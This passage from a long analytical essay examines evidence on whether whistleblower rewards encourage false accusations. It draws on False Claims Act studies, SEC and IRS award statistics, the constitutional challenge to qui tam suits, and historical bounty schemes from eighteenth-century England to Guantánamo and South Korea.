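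It is also unclear how many of the successful declined suits were sound. Dividing the Department's totals by Kwok's counts gives an average recovery of about $2 million in declined suits by 2009, compared with $14 million in suits the Department joined. The Department may have joined the suits over the biggest frauds. Some companies may also have paid modest sums to settle weak accusations, in which case even the 6 percent figure overstates how many declined suits were sound. About 94 percent of all the money from declined suits has come after 2009, so Kwok's figures describe a period when relators seldom took a large case to the end without the Department's help.

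A refusal to intervene should therefore lower one's confidence in a claim without settling the matter.

### What happened when rewards grew

A better test would raise the reward in some places, leave it unchanged in others, and compare the suits that followed. Heese and colleagues found a close approximation in the federal courts. The 94 district courts belong to 12 regional circuits, and a ruling by one circuit's appeals court binds only the district courts below it. Three rulings made whistleblower suits more lucrative in a single circuit.

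- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, ruled that the Department could not veto settlements in suits that it had declined. Relators there could bargain more freely. The researchers treat this effect as ending in 2001, when the same court opened the way for judges to reduce triple damages as excessive.
- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit ruled that damages could exceed the amount in the relator's original complaint.
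- In 2007 a case in the Seventh Circuit ended in favour of penalties far larger than the government's loss.

The researchers used 5,138 suits from 1994 to 2012 that Engstrom had obtained from the Department through freedom-of-information requests. They measured how the suits changed in the affected courts after each ruling and subtracted the change in other courts over the same period. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes nationwide trends. They also controlled for each court's workload, the hours its government lawyers worked, and local employment. Appeals courts assign judges to cases at random, so the timing of a ruling should be largely unrelated to the amount of fraud in the region.

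After a ruling that raised rewards, relators filed 6.9 percent more suits in the affected courts, and the Department investigated the average suit for 36.5 percent longer. The share of suits that it joined most likely rose by 3.2 percentage points, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3 points. If larger rewards had mainly attracted people with nothing to report, the Department would probably have closed the average suit sooner and joined a smaller share. The researchers conclude that the evidence doesn't support the critics' fear of a wave of meritless suits.

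These results are the best available on the Act, and they count against the simplest form of the objection to rewards. They are weaker evidence that the additional suits were more accurate than the old ones. In the average court, about 18.5 percent of suits settled. If 100 suits increase by 6.9 percent and the settlement rate rises by three points, the number of settlements goes from 18.5 to about 23. If the new suits account for the whole difference, roughly two in three of them settled, more than three times the usual rate. It is hard to believe that the people whom a slightly larger reward tempted into court had such strong cases.

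A more likely explanation is that the rulings also changed what happened to suits that relators would have filed anyway. Heese and colleagues say that the 1994 ruling might have made the Department intervene more often, to stop relators and companies from making deals at its expense. A company facing larger damages or penalties also has more reason to settle the same accusation. Intervention and settlement could therefore rise even if the claims were no more likely to be true.

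The researchers checked for changes in the Department's behaviour by repeating the analysis on False Claims Act cases that the Department had started without a whistleblower. They found significantly smaller effects, which makes it less likely that the Department had put more effort into every fraud case in those regions. The test can't rule out the explanation about the 1994 decision, because cases without relators have no relators' settlements.

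Longer investigations can also have more than one explanation. Heese and colleagues take them as a sign of valuable information, since the Department can dismiss an empty claim quickly. But the Department might also spend longer on a case because more money is at stake or the claim is harder to check.

Relators can choose among courts when a company operates in several regions, so the increase might have come from suits that would otherwise have been filed elsewhere. The researchers found no matching fall in the unaffected courts. Their results also held under a statistical method that treats the three rulings separately. However, only three circuits changed, so an unrelated development in one of them could have influenced the averages.

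The study is also missing about 2,500 suits from the period that were still under seal when the Department released its list. Many were waiting for an investigation to finish. In others, the judge or the Department had forgotten to lift the seal, or the relator still worked for the company and had persuaded the court to keep the seal in place. Outsiders can't tell whether these suits were better or worse than the rest. The data also omit complaints that employees made only to their employers. The researchers warn that a reward program under another law might work differently.

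### Do rewards make employees bypass their employers?

Critics also say that a reward encourages employees to go straight to the authorities, and that those who do so are more likely to be seeking money than reporting a real problem. Heese and colleagues read the court papers in 1,335 suits by employees. Most of the employees had told someone at the company first, usually a supervisor or a senior manager. Larger rewards had no detectable effect on the share of suits that began with an internal report. The estimated effect lay between a fall of 1.5 percentage points and a rise of 3.3.

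About 30 percent of suits by employees who went straight to the authorities settled, against 25 percent where the employee had complained internally. The average settlement was about the same, so the cases taken straight to the authorities weren't weaker either. This is only a comparison of two groups, and companies may have fixed some of the problems that employees raised internally before they became lawsuits.

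Senior managers settled their suits somewhat more often than ordinary employees did, at 33 percent compared with 25 percent. Ordinary employees filed about 59 percent of the employee suits, while senior managers filed only 4 percent. Senior managers may have better evidence, or companies may be keener to avoid a trial at which one of their own executives testifies.

### What relators risk, and what they can expect

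In the previous section's model, honest insiders weigh a possible reward against the damage to their careers. The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales published evidence on both in 2010. They examined who had exposed each of 216 corporate frauds from 1996 to 2004. Employees exposed the largest share, 17 percent, while auditors exposed 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent, according to the summary by Heese and colleagues. Of 17 employee whistleblowers, 82 percent had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. The economists concluded that employees "seem to lose outright" by reporting.

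That finding helps explain why so few people report for money they are unlikely to receive, but it comes from a very small group and from frauds that became public. Heese and colleagues studied a larger group, comparing up to 1,168 relators with people of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. One, five and ten years after the suit, the relators' annual income was about $5,500 to $6,500 lower, as estimated from the neighbourhoods where people lived. The researchers found no meaningful difference in divorces or legal trouble, and no increase in bankruptcies.

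They compared this loss with an expected reward of about $140,000, which is the 18.5 percent chance of a settlement multiplied by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a relator's share of 20 percent. Losing $6,500 a year for ten years would cost $65,000, so on these figures the average relator gains more than they lose.

Few relators fit this average, because more than four in five suits bring no settlement, and relators bear the loss whether or not their suit settles. Among employees who had first complained internally, 37 percent said that the company had fired them, and only about 20 percent reported no retaliation. These accounts are unverified, but a fabricator who expected similar treatment would have to be very sure that the false evidence would be believed. The figures also exclude people who considered their chances and stayed silent. If those people had more to lose, the potential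 losses from reporting are greater than the relators' experience suggests.

### Professional relators and business rivals

The Act allows customers, suppliers, competitors and strangers to sue as relators, as well as employees. Critics worry most about people who sue repeatedly. In an interview with Stanford Law School, Engstrom said that these "professional" relators accounted for nearly a fifth of all filings. Many of them are outside investigators with no first-hand knowledge of the company, and some work from data they obtained from the government.

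Engstrom (2012), in *Harnessing the Private Attorney General*, found that repeat relators win less often than people who sue once, but recover substantially more when they win. They look worse than ordinary insiders when judged by how many of their claims are accurate, though they may look better when judged by money recovered. A relator who files many suits can afford to lose some if one large success pays for the rest, but the companies that have to answer the losing suits don't share in that benefit.

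Engstrom also found that law firms that specialise in representing relators win more often and uncover larger frauds than less experienced firms. This fits the idea that lawyers who are paid only if they win turn away clients with weak cases, but it doesn't prove it, because the best-known firms also attract the best cases.

The legal blog post *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs* (2012) reports from the same research that rivals of the accused company show the opposite pattern, succeeding quite often but winning small amounts. Engstrom suggests that some competitors sue as part of a wider business dispute and care less about the size of the recovery. If so, their accusations are fairly reliable despite their poor motives, which is a reason not to judge a claim by the character of the person who makes it. However, the success rate is based largely on settlements, so it is an imperfect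 measure of whether the accusations are true.

### The constitutional challenge

Several companies now argue that private citizens have no right to bring these suits. In September 2024 a federal judge in Florida, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, became the first to agree. A doctor, Clarissa Zafirov, had accused her employer, Florida Medical Associates, of misrepresenting patients' conditions to Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. The Department declined to join, and she pursued the suit alone for five years. Mizelle dismissed the case, holding that a relator uses the powers of a government officer without having been properly appointed as one.

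The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida, reversed that decision on September 1, 2026. It reasoned that a relator does not hold a continuing public office, because the role lasts for a single case, carries no salary, and belongs to one person who can rarely be replaced (National Law Review, *Qui Tam Survives*, 2026). Chenery noted in *What The 11th Circ.'s Qui Tam Ruling Left Unanswered* (November 2026) that every other appeals court to consider the question had reached the same result.

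The ruling settled only the argument about appointments. National Law Review's *The Battle Continues* explains that Zafirov's case has gone back to the Florida court, which must now consider two other clauses of the Constitution. One gives the President executive power, and the other requires the President to see that the laws are carried out. Justices Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett have expressed doubts about these suits, so the question may well reach the Supreme Court.

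Janssen raised the same challenge in its appeal of the $1.6 billion verdict, which the Third Circuit heard in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate*, Judge Cindy Chung asked why the challengers had attacked every whistleblower suit instead of only those that a relator pursues alone. A ruling limited to those suits would leave most of the Act's recoveries in place. But it would also prevent a relator with a true claim against a powerful company from taking it to a jury when the Department lacked the staff or the will to act.

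## The SEC and IRS reward programs

If the Justice Department declines a relator's case, the relator can still pursue it in court. Someone who sends a tip to the SEC cannot, and earns nothing unless the agency wins a case and collects money. A false tip therefore has little chance of earning a reward, but sending one takes almost no effort. Two people sent the SEC about 33,000 tips in three years.

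### What the SEC pays for

Congress created the SEC program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened financial regulation after the banking crisis. According to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Whistleblower Awards Reach Historic Low in Award Size*, the Senate committee that drafted it wanted generous rewards because insiders who told the truth risked "career suicide". The program has since been a model for other proposals, including a bill to reward reports of chip smuggling.

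The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the conditions for an award. A whistleblower must come forward voluntarily, before the SEC or certain other authorities ask about the matter. The information must be original and lead to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. All the whistleblowers who qualify in a case share a total award of 10 to 30 percent of what the SEC collects.

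Original information can come from independent knowledge, which is the SEC's term for what a whistleblower learned first-hand, or from independent analysis, such as a study of public accounts that uncovers something most people have missed. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), 37 of that year's 47 award recipients relied on knowledge, four on analysis and six on both. About 38 percent of recipients, or roughly 18 people, were outsiders, a group that can include investors and competitors. At most ten of them used analysis, so at least eight relied on knowledge alone. These figures cover only successful tips, so they can't be used to judge whether insiders are right more often without the same breakdown for everyone who sent a tip.

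Suppose a court orders a company to pay $15 million and the SEC collects $10 million. The whistleblower can expect between $1 million and $3 million. The award would probably be $3 million, because since 2020 the SEC has presumed a 30 percent award when the maximum would be $5 million or less and the whistleblower has done nothing to forfeit the presumption. The SEC applied it in about 90 percent of eligible cases in fiscal 2024. A lawyer who charges 30 percent would take $900,000 of the award, leaving the whistleblower with $2.1 million. If the court had ordered the company to pay only $900,000, the whistleblower would have received nothing.

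In larger cases the SEC weighs how important the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. When two people shared about $98 million in 2024, the one whose tip started the investigations received about $82 million, and the other, who came later and helped with one aspect, received about $16 million. Reporting inside the company first can raise the share. One employee who kept complaining internally until the employer investigated itself and went to the SEC received more than $37 million. The SEC pays less to people who took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it.

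### Safeguards against lies

An SEC whistleblower can remain anonymous but must then use a lawyer to claim an award. The lawyer has to verify the client's identity, and the SEC learns it before paying. Anonymous accusations therefore reach the agency through a professional with a reputation to protect. People who give their names can file without a lawyer.

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, anyone who knowingly gives the SEC false information loses the right to an award. Prosecutors can also charge that person under the general federal law against false statements, which carries up to five years in prison.

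The SEC can also permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous award claims. It barred one person in fiscal 2024 and five in fiscal 2025. The rule applies only to award claims, which people file after the SEC has won a case, so it does not stop someone who sends thousands of worthless tips but never claims an award.

The strongest safeguard is that the SEC pays only after a case has succeeded. In the earlier example of the engineer and her colleague, a false report became worthwhile when the authority mistakenly paid for one in 20 false reports. To be paid by the SEC, a liar would have to fool the investigators, and the company would then have to agree to pay over $1 million or be ordered to by a court. After that, the whistleblower office asks the investigators what the tip contributed, and lawyers elsewhere in the agency review the office's recommendation.

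The SEC also punishes companies that try to stop people from reporting to it. It brought 11 such cases in fiscal 2024, a record. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over settlement agreements that let clients answer the SEC's questions but barred them from contacting it first. Seven other companies together paid more than $3 million over agreements that, among other things, made employees give up any future whistleblower award. An employee bound by such an agreement may stay silent about a real fraud however large the reward, so the number of true tips depends on this enforcement as well as on the rewards.

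### The flood from two senders

Tips to the SEC go to its Office of Market Intelligence, where lawyers, accountants and market specialists decide which ones deserve a closer look. A separate whistleblower office, which had 18 attorneys in 2024, not counting managers, assesses the award claims.

The two prolific senders accounted for more than half of all whistleblower tips in fiscal 2024, or about 38 a day. The table combines the SEC's counts with award and enforcement figures from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*.

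| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | From the two senders | From everyone else | Awards ($ million) | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about 11,400 | about 600 | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | under 11,000 | 255 | 583 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 | 60 | 456 |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | – | – | 158 | 348 |

Lawyers including a former head of the SEC's whistleblower office noticed the effect in 2024. Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* pointed out that tips from everyone else had been level or slightly falling since 2022, when the SEC received 12,322 in all. The lawyers thought the program had probably peaked. The fiscal 2025 figures are evidence against that, because tips from everyone else rose by more than a third, although the total rose by only 8 percent. We can't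 compare the 26,000 tips of fiscal 2026 with these numbers without knowing how many the same two people sent.

The two senders' tips also distort other statistics. Market manipulation was the most common complaint in fiscal 2024, at 37 percent, but the SEC warns that this figure includes their tips. More tips came from South Carolina than from any other state, followed by Florida, California, Texas and New York, which all have several times as many people. One of the two senders could account for that, although the SEC doesn't say where either of them lives.

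These tips do not prove that rewards attract worthless reports. Two people are unlikely to have inside knowledge of 33,000 frauds, but the SEC has not said that the tips were false, that the senders wanted money or that they applied for an award. The senders may sincerely believe that they see manipulation everywhere. If so, their tips are mistaken, and a smaller reward would make little difference. Australia's benefits agency received a large number of tips without paying for any.

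The former officials have a stronger case when they say that the flood of tips takes staff away from real fraud. At Nyreröd and Spagnolo's average of $2,263 to process a claim, 12,000 tips would cost about $27 million a year. The true cost must be far lower, since nobody studies the thousandth message from a familiar sender as carefully as the first. But if one of those messages is right, the staff may well miss it.

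In *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, Jarvis (2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers say artificial intelligence is causing a surge of tips, some of which may eventually lead to "compelling" cases. These lawyers profit from successful tips, and the surge could include reports about AI companies as well as reports written with AI. A chatbot that drafts a detailed accusation in seconds makes filing easier for honest people and liars alike, and it makes detail weaker evidence that a tip is genuine. The SEC (2026) has opened an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics to search for patterns of misconduct and speed up document review. Its tools could help staff sort tips, but someone still has to compare an accusation with the company's records.

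### Why awards divided by tips is not an accuracy rate

In fiscal 2024 the SEC paid 47 people and received 24,980 tips, a ratio of 0.19 percent. In fiscal 2025 it paid 48 people and received about 27,000 tips, a ratio of 0.18 percent. An opponent of rewards could conclude from these ratios that more than 99 percent of tips are worthless.

Removing the two senders raises the ratios to about 0.43 and 0.32 percent, even though the other tips are unchanged. The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals of every kind in fiscal 2025, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), but about half of them didn't count as whistleblower tips. Dividing by that total would wrongly halve the ratio.

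A true tip can fail to earn an award for many reasons. In a hypothetical example, an agency receives 1,000 tips, of which 400 are true.

- It already knows about the wrongdoing in 150 of them.
- It lacks the staff or the proof to pursue another 150.
- It deals with 80 through a warning or a penalty of $1 million or less.
- The other 20 concern cases with larger penalties, but in 17 of them someone else supplied the decisive evidence or the company can't pay.

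Three people receive awards, so the ratio is 0.3 percent, even though 40 percent of the tips were true. A second agency would have the same ratio if it received 1,000 tips of which only 50 were true, pursued every one of them, and also paid three people.

The SEC also counts awards by person and tips by submission, so one recipient may have sent several tips. A recipient can be counted twice in a year if two separate orders grant them awards. Awards come years after tips, and some have to wait until the company pays. In fiscal 2025 the SEC credited one whistleblower with explaining complicated transactions and identifying key witnesses, but paid nothing because it had not yet collected any money.

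Awards also depend on how many cases the SEC chooses to bring. Enforcement actions fell by 56 percent between fiscal 2023 and 2026, which the SEC's leaders describe as a deliberate choice of quality over quantity. The decline is not evidence that whistleblowers became less truthful. Because awards lag behind cases, it may reduce awards for years, regardless of the quality of the tips.

Figures for short periods are especially misleading. The SEC denied all 24 award claims that it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 (Whistleblower Network News, *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*). But by the end of the year it had paid 65 people more than $158 million, according to a whistleblower law firm's account (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*). That was the most recipients since fiscal 2023 (Legal 500, 2026, *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year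 In Review*).

Award amounts are no better as a measure of accuracy. Between fiscal 2024 and 2025, the total awarded fell by three-quarters while the number of recipients rose by one. The average award dropped from $5.4 million to $1.25 million, largely because 2025 had no award close to the previous year's $98 million one. Averages also mislead people who are deciding whether to report. The average for fiscal 2026 was about $2.4 million, but partway through the year Whistleblower Network News put the median, excluding extreme cases, below $500,000.

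The number of investigations that end without a case is a slightly better indicator of how many tips are wrong. The SEC closed 1,095 such investigations in fiscal 2025 (Orrick, 2026) and filed 456 enforcement actions. Some of the closed investigations presumably began with a tip that turned out to be wrong, but others began with the SEC's own staff or ended because the evidence was too thin to take to court.

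### Why a denied claim is not a false tip

The SEC denied awards to 275 people in fiscal 2025, nearly six times as many as it paid. People can apply only after the SEC has won or settled a case. It posts a notice of each case with sanctions above $1 million, and anyone who thinks they contributed has 90 days to apply. A denial therefore usually concerns a company that a court or the SEC has already sanctioned. The SEC decides whether the applicant's information helped the case, and it can deny an award even if the information was accurate.

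The SEC gives several reasons for denying awards. The applicant may have come forward only after investigators asked. The information may have come from someone else, or the investigators may never have received or used it. Some applicants had never sent the SEC their information.

A federal appeals court upheld one such denial in a case described in Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*. A man had told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme, but he gave the SEC the same information only when its investigation was well under way. The SEC denied him an award because he was late, so a researcher would be wrong to count his claim as a false report.

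Denied claims also don't show how honest tipsters are. Some people look through the SEC's notices and apply for awards in cases they had nothing to do with. The five people the SEC barred in fiscal 2025 had repeatedly done this or filed other frivolous claims. Making an unfounded claim for money is different from falsely accusing a company, because the SEC had already established the wrongdoing without the claimant's help.

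An award is much better evidence that a tip was right, because investigators have used the information and confirmed what it contributed, but it doesn't show that every allegation in the tip was true. Companies settle many SEC cases, and in fiscal 2026 the agency dropped its 1972 policy against settling with defendants who publicly deny its allegations. More companies may now pay a sanction while insisting that the whistleblower was wrong.

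### What the studies measured

Researchers have looked at the cases that regulators bring, at how companies behave and at what people do in experiments.

In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde matched government records of employees' allegations with enforcement actions over false company accounts. They then compared the actions that involved a whistleblower with those that didn't. When a whistleblower was involved, companies and their employees paid larger penalties, executives received longer prison sentences, and regulators began proceedings sooner.

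This suggests that employees' information is useful once the government has a case. The comparison leaves out accusations that led to no enforcement action, so it can't show how many employees were wrong. The larger penalties might also be due to the size of the fraud, since a bigger fraud is more likely both to have a witness and to bring a heavy penalty. Most of the cases also date from before the SEC paid its first award in 2012, so they are better evidence about whistleblowers in general than about those who hope to be paid.

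*Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compares companies that were already exposed to whistleblower rewards before the SEC's program began with companies that were not. The first group had investment from pension funds in states whose false-claims laws let insiders seek a reward if accounting fraud cost those funds money. If rewards deter fraud, the SEC's program should have affected the second group more. Berger and Lee estimated that the likelihood of accounting fraud fell by about 12 to 22 percent in the second group relative to the first.

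That is a substantial benefit, but a change in companies' behavior doesn't show how accurate the tips were. A company that expects its employees to report fraud may behave better even if most of the tips about other companies are wrong. Givati's model allows for this combination. The researchers also had to infer the amount of fraud from detected cases. A reward could make detection more likely, which would tend to hide part of any fall in fraud.

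The $1 million threshold can give whistleblowers a reason to wait. An accountant who finds a fraud that would bring a $700,000 sanction has no prospect of an award today, but if the fraud grows and the sanction reaches $1.1 million, the award could be as much as $330,000. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* (Berger, Perreault and Wainberg, 2017) describes an experiment in which a reward with a minimum threshold led people to delay reporting. The researchers' explanation is that an offer of money can displace a person's sense of duty, so that someone who would have reported a small fraud on principle starts to consider whether reporting pays. Participants in such an experiment have neither a job nor a real award at stake, so the size of the effect in a company is uncertain.

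The SEC tries to discourage delay by reducing awards, as it did in three cases in fiscal 2024 and eight in fiscal 2025. These reductions affect only people who eventually reported and won an award, and employees can wait for reasons other than greed, such as fear or a hope that managers will act. Delay could make a tip more accurate if the employee spends the time collecting evidence, but investors keep losing money in the meantime.

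In *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023), Platt used records about whistleblowers' lawyers to study who wins awards. A small number of lawyers who handle these cases repeatedly, including former SEC officials, represent a disproportionate share of the winners. Platt argues that the SEC has in effect handed part of the work of sorting tips to private lawyers.

If those lawyers accept only clients with good evidence, they improve the average tip and save the SEC time. But the same pattern would appear if SEC staff paid more attention to tips from former colleagues. An employee with an accurate tip and no well-known lawyer might then lose to someone with weaker evidence and better representation. Engstrom's results on specialist law firms in False Claims Act suits leave the same question open. Answering it would require comparing equally strong tips from people with and without such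 lawyers.

### Why the IRS closes claims

The IRS tends to emphasise the successes of its program. On National Whistleblower Day in July 2026, it highlighted the role of tipsters in exposing tax fraud and recovering unpaid tax (Cohn, 2026, *IRS marks National Whistleblower Day*). The agency's annual reports are more useful for judging accuracy, because they also explain why failed claims were closed.

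The IRS requires more of a claimant at the start than the SEC does. Anyone who wants an IRS award has to sign the claim personally, under penalty of perjury, so a lawyer can't file it for an unnamed client. This requirement should deter some liars, but it may also deter honest employees who fear exposure, even though the IRS keeps claimants' names confidential.

Most claims still fail early because they are too vague or involve too little money, as Nyreröd's figures showed. The IRS groups allegations that are not specific, not credible or speculative under one of its reasons for closing a claim, which hides large differences between these faults.

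Suppose three people report a restaurant owner who really is hiding cash sales. A waiter has seen the owner pocket the takings but can't say how much or in which years, so his claim is not specific. A neighbour has noticed the owner's new car and guesses the money is untaxed, which is speculative. A former business partner has seen the second set of accounts but gets the dates wrong and is suing the owner, so an examiner decides he isn't credible. The IRS could close all three claims for the same stated reason, even though all three accusations are true.

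Many claimants send in too little information for an examiner to use, which burdens the program. Some of these claims must be false, including some that people invented, but the number is unknown because the IRS closed them without testing the facts.

The claims it did investigate are more informative. According to Nyreröd's figures, 2 to 5 percent of closures were full awards, and in most years 2 to 7 percent followed a fruitless investigation. If those were the only outcomes of an investigation, between 22 and 71 percent of investigated claims would have succeeded in those years. In the year when 17 percent of closures followed a fruitless investigation, at most 23 percent would have succeeded.

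The range is wide because the yearly figures vary and both groups are small. It is also incomplete, because some investigations lead to a partial award, and the IRS can find wrongdoing and still be unable to collect. Investigators choose the most promising claims, so the rate for all claims is probably lower. Even so, this calculation separates claims that failed when checked from claims that nobody checked, which the SEC's ratio of awards to tips can't do.

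Either agency could learn much more by picking a few hundred rejected tips at random each year and investigating them fully. The IRS is particularly well placed to test the effect of money, since it also accepts reports of tax fraud from people who don't ask for an award. It could check random samples of both kinds of report to see whether people who hope to be paid are wrong more often. People who ask for awards may know about different frauds from those who don't, so the samples would need to match on the type of tax and the amount at stake.

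## Bounty schemes that produced fabricated accusations

The SEC and IRS pay only after the government has collected money. Some older and cruder schemes paid as soon as a court convicted someone or a prisoner was handed over. In eighteenth-century England, people staged robberies to collect such rewards and got at least one innocent man hanged. The other cases in this section offer much weaker evidence that rewards led people to lie.

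### Rewards for convictions in eighteenth-century England

England relied on victims to prosecute crimes, and many preferred to settle privately or do nothing. *Blood Money and the Bloody Code* (Clayton and Shoemaker, 2022) describes how the state tried to change this with rewards. From 1692, Parliament offered £40 to anyone who caught and successfully prosecuted a highway robber. Later laws extended the reward to burglars, housebreakers and counterfeiters. For most of the years between 1720 and 1752, the Crown added £100 for street robberies in and around London. The total of £140 was more than three years' expenses for an artisan's family.

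At the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, about 95 percent of full convictions for robbery, burglary and housebreaking led to a £40 reward. Judges divided each reward, typically among seven people, who might include the victim, the witnesses and whoever had made the arrest. Claimants received nothing if the jury acquitted the defendant or convicted him of a lesser offence.

The jury was therefore the main check on a false accusation. *The Trial*, a history of the period's courts, reports that juries acquitted about two-fifths of defendants. But jurors had to rely largely on witnesses who would share the reward for a conviction, and witnesses who lied together would seem to corroborate one another.

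The rewards encouraged "thief-takers", private individuals who caught thieves or returned stolen goods for a fee. The most famous, Jonathan Wild, had as many as 150 thieves prosecuted between 1714 and 1724. He also staged crimes and had innocent men convicted of them, and the authorities executed him in 1725. John Waller, who worked alone, repeatedly accused innocent men of highway robbery between 1730 and 1732. Juries acquitted several, and judges doubted his evidence enough to reprieve all but one of the men they had sentenced to death.

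Stephen Macdaniel led a gang that could supply several witnesses. A pamphlet of 1755, *The lives of Stephen M'daniel, John Berry, James Egan*, reports that a porter named Kidden was hanged at Tyburn for a highway robbery on the gang's false evidence, and credits a man named Cox with exposing the gang. According to a later pamphlet, *Hone's interesting history of the memorable blood conspiracy*, the gang also induced two boys to commit a robbery so that it could collect the reward for their conviction. A careful court might have discovered that Kidden was innocent, but the boys had committed a robbery, so in their case a court would also have had to ask who arranged it.

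Courts eventually convicted the gang's leading members. According to Hone's pamphlet, they had "sworn away the lives of seventy poor creatures" and received £1,720. Seventy rewards of £40 would have totalled £2,800, so the gang must have shared some of the money with others, failed to earn a reward in some cases, or had fewer victims. The pamphlet is a polemic, so its figures may be unreliable.

Historians disagree about how common such frauds were. Clayton and Shoemaker found little evidence of widespread corruption beyond the known scandals. Of the 485 people they identified as receiving rewards between 1728 and 1733, 91.5 percent appeared in the records of only one court session. Ruth Paley, who studied the thief-takers of Macdaniel's time, believes corruption was endemic. The records can't settle the disagreement, because a conviction won by successful perjury looks the same in them as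 any other.

Conviction rates provide broader evidence of exaggeration. Between 1720 and 1751, the Old Bailey convicted 52.8 percent of highway robbery defendants on the full charge, compared with 32.6 percent of defendants for all offences. Yet the overall conviction rate for rewarded offences was not especially high when convictions on lesser charges are included. Clayton and Shoemaker conclude that witnesses who wanted the reward pushed for a conviction on the full charge, which carried the death penalty. Some prosecutors may have exaggerated the violence in an ordinary theft to turn it into a robbery. Juries may also have taken robbery more seriously.

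An Old Bailey clerk told a parliamentary committee in 1816 that the rewards probably "warp the minds of witnesses". Parliament abolished them in 1818, amid concerns that they encouraged perjury and made juries reluctant to convict.

### Bounties in Afghanistan and Pakistan after 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States offered money for the capture of al-Qaeda and Taliban members. One leaflet distributed in Afghanistan promised "wealth and power beyond your dreams" and millions of dollars. Another offered about $4,285 to any citizen who helped capture a fighter. These rewards required a capture but not a conviction.

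Denbeaux, Denbeaux and colleagues (2006) argue in *Report on Guantanamo Detainees* that soldiers had little opportunity to check a captor's story, because bounty hunters often disappeared soon after handing someone over. The military began formal hearings at its Guantánamo Bay prison in 2004, when most detainees had been in custody for about two years. Before each hearing, the government had determined that the detainee was an "enemy combatant", which could mean someone who had supported the Taliban or al-Qaeda without fighting.

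Researchers at Seton Hall University's law school analysed the government's summaries of its evidence against 517 detainees. They report that Pakistan or the Northern Alliance, an Afghan force opposed to the Taliban, had captured 86 percent of the detainees, but this figure covers only the 56 percent whose captor the summaries identify. The summaries attribute 47 percent of all 517 captures to Pakistan or the Northern Alliance and give no captor for 44 percent, so the true share could be anywhere from 47 to 91 percent.

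The figures are based on who captured the detainees while bounties were on offer, not on whether anyone was paid for a particular person. Even the highest figure is therefore not a count of false accusations. A Pakistani officer could also have collected a bounty for a real al-Qaeda member.

The strongest evidence of error concerns the Uighurs, members of a Muslim minority who had fled persecution in China. Bounty hunters captured them in Pakistan, and the United States held at least two dozen at Guantánamo as enemy combatants but later decided that many were not. Denbeaux and colleagues point out that the evidence against the Uighurs resembled the evidence against other detainees and was sometimes stronger, so the government may have been wrong about others too. That is a good reason to doubt the government's decisions, but it doesn't prove that the captors lied. Someone who found armed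 foreigners fleeing Afghanistan might sincerely have taken them for al-Qaeda fighters.

Two of the researchers were also lawyers for Guantánamo detainees. The report relied on the government's own documents, which limited the scope for bias, and the Seton Hall Center for Policy and Research later told Congress that it had accepted as true everything the government said about the detainees. Some of the report's inferences are still questionable. For example, when the government described someone as belonging to "al Qaeda or Taliban", the researchers concluded that he belonged to neither.

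Brookings, a research institute in Washington, later compiled the government's allegations against the detainees who remained. The government alleged that 64 of them had been captured in incriminating circumstances, such as in combat, in a military surrender or with senior al-Qaeda figures. It also alleged that the names or aliases of 71 appeared in material seized from al-Qaeda, such as computers and membership lists. If these allegations are accurate, the case against many detainees did not depend on a bounty hunter's word.

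The bounties therefore led the United States to detain some people it later cleared. It remains unknown how many of them were accused by someone who knew the accusation was false.

### South Korea's professional reporters

South Korea has offered rewards for reporting many kinds of offence, and some people make a living from them. Koreans sarcastically call these people "paparazzi". FurdLog's *Democratization of the Surveillance State* (2013) quotes a press article about a former English tutor, Mr. Im, who secretly filmed people breaking the law and took the evidence to officials. He said he earned about $85,000 a year, three times his income as a tutor.

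Tax informants have become professionals too. Rewards for reporting tax evasion rose from 11.5 billion won in 2017 to 15 billion won in 2019, when the tax service received 22,444 reports, according to figures a member of parliament gave the journalist Lee. The figures show that the business grew, but not how many reports were true.

These accounts contain no proven case of a staged or fabricated offence. The paparazzi are unpopular, and Im himself said that some people hated them, but being paid to watch one's neighbours is different from inventing offences.

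The clearest fraud in the business targeted trainees instead. Jo's *High Income Possible as Paparazzi* reports that Seoul's authorities charged three people, including the heads of a "paparazzi academy", with misleading trainees about how much they could earn. The academy sold them hidden cameras worth 60,000 won for 1.6 million won each. In another case, people claimed online that reward-seekers were searching rubbish bags for items in the wrong bag. Asia Economy's *100,000 Won Fine for Discarding Tomato Stems and Chicken Bones with Meat* reports that the searchers were official inspectors.

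### New York's idling trucks

New York City also pays people to film offences, and its rules make the evidence easy to check. The city prohibits most vehicles from idling for more than three minutes, or one minute near schools and parks. Since 2018, residents who submit videos of idling trucks and buses have been able to receive 25 percent of the fine. Land Line's *NYC’s anti-idling ‘bounty hunter’ program challenged in federal court* (2026) puts the usual reward at $87.50, from a $350 fine. Fines can reach $2,000, according to McGill's *New York City residents get paid to report polluting commercial vehicles* (2025), so a video can earn at most $500.

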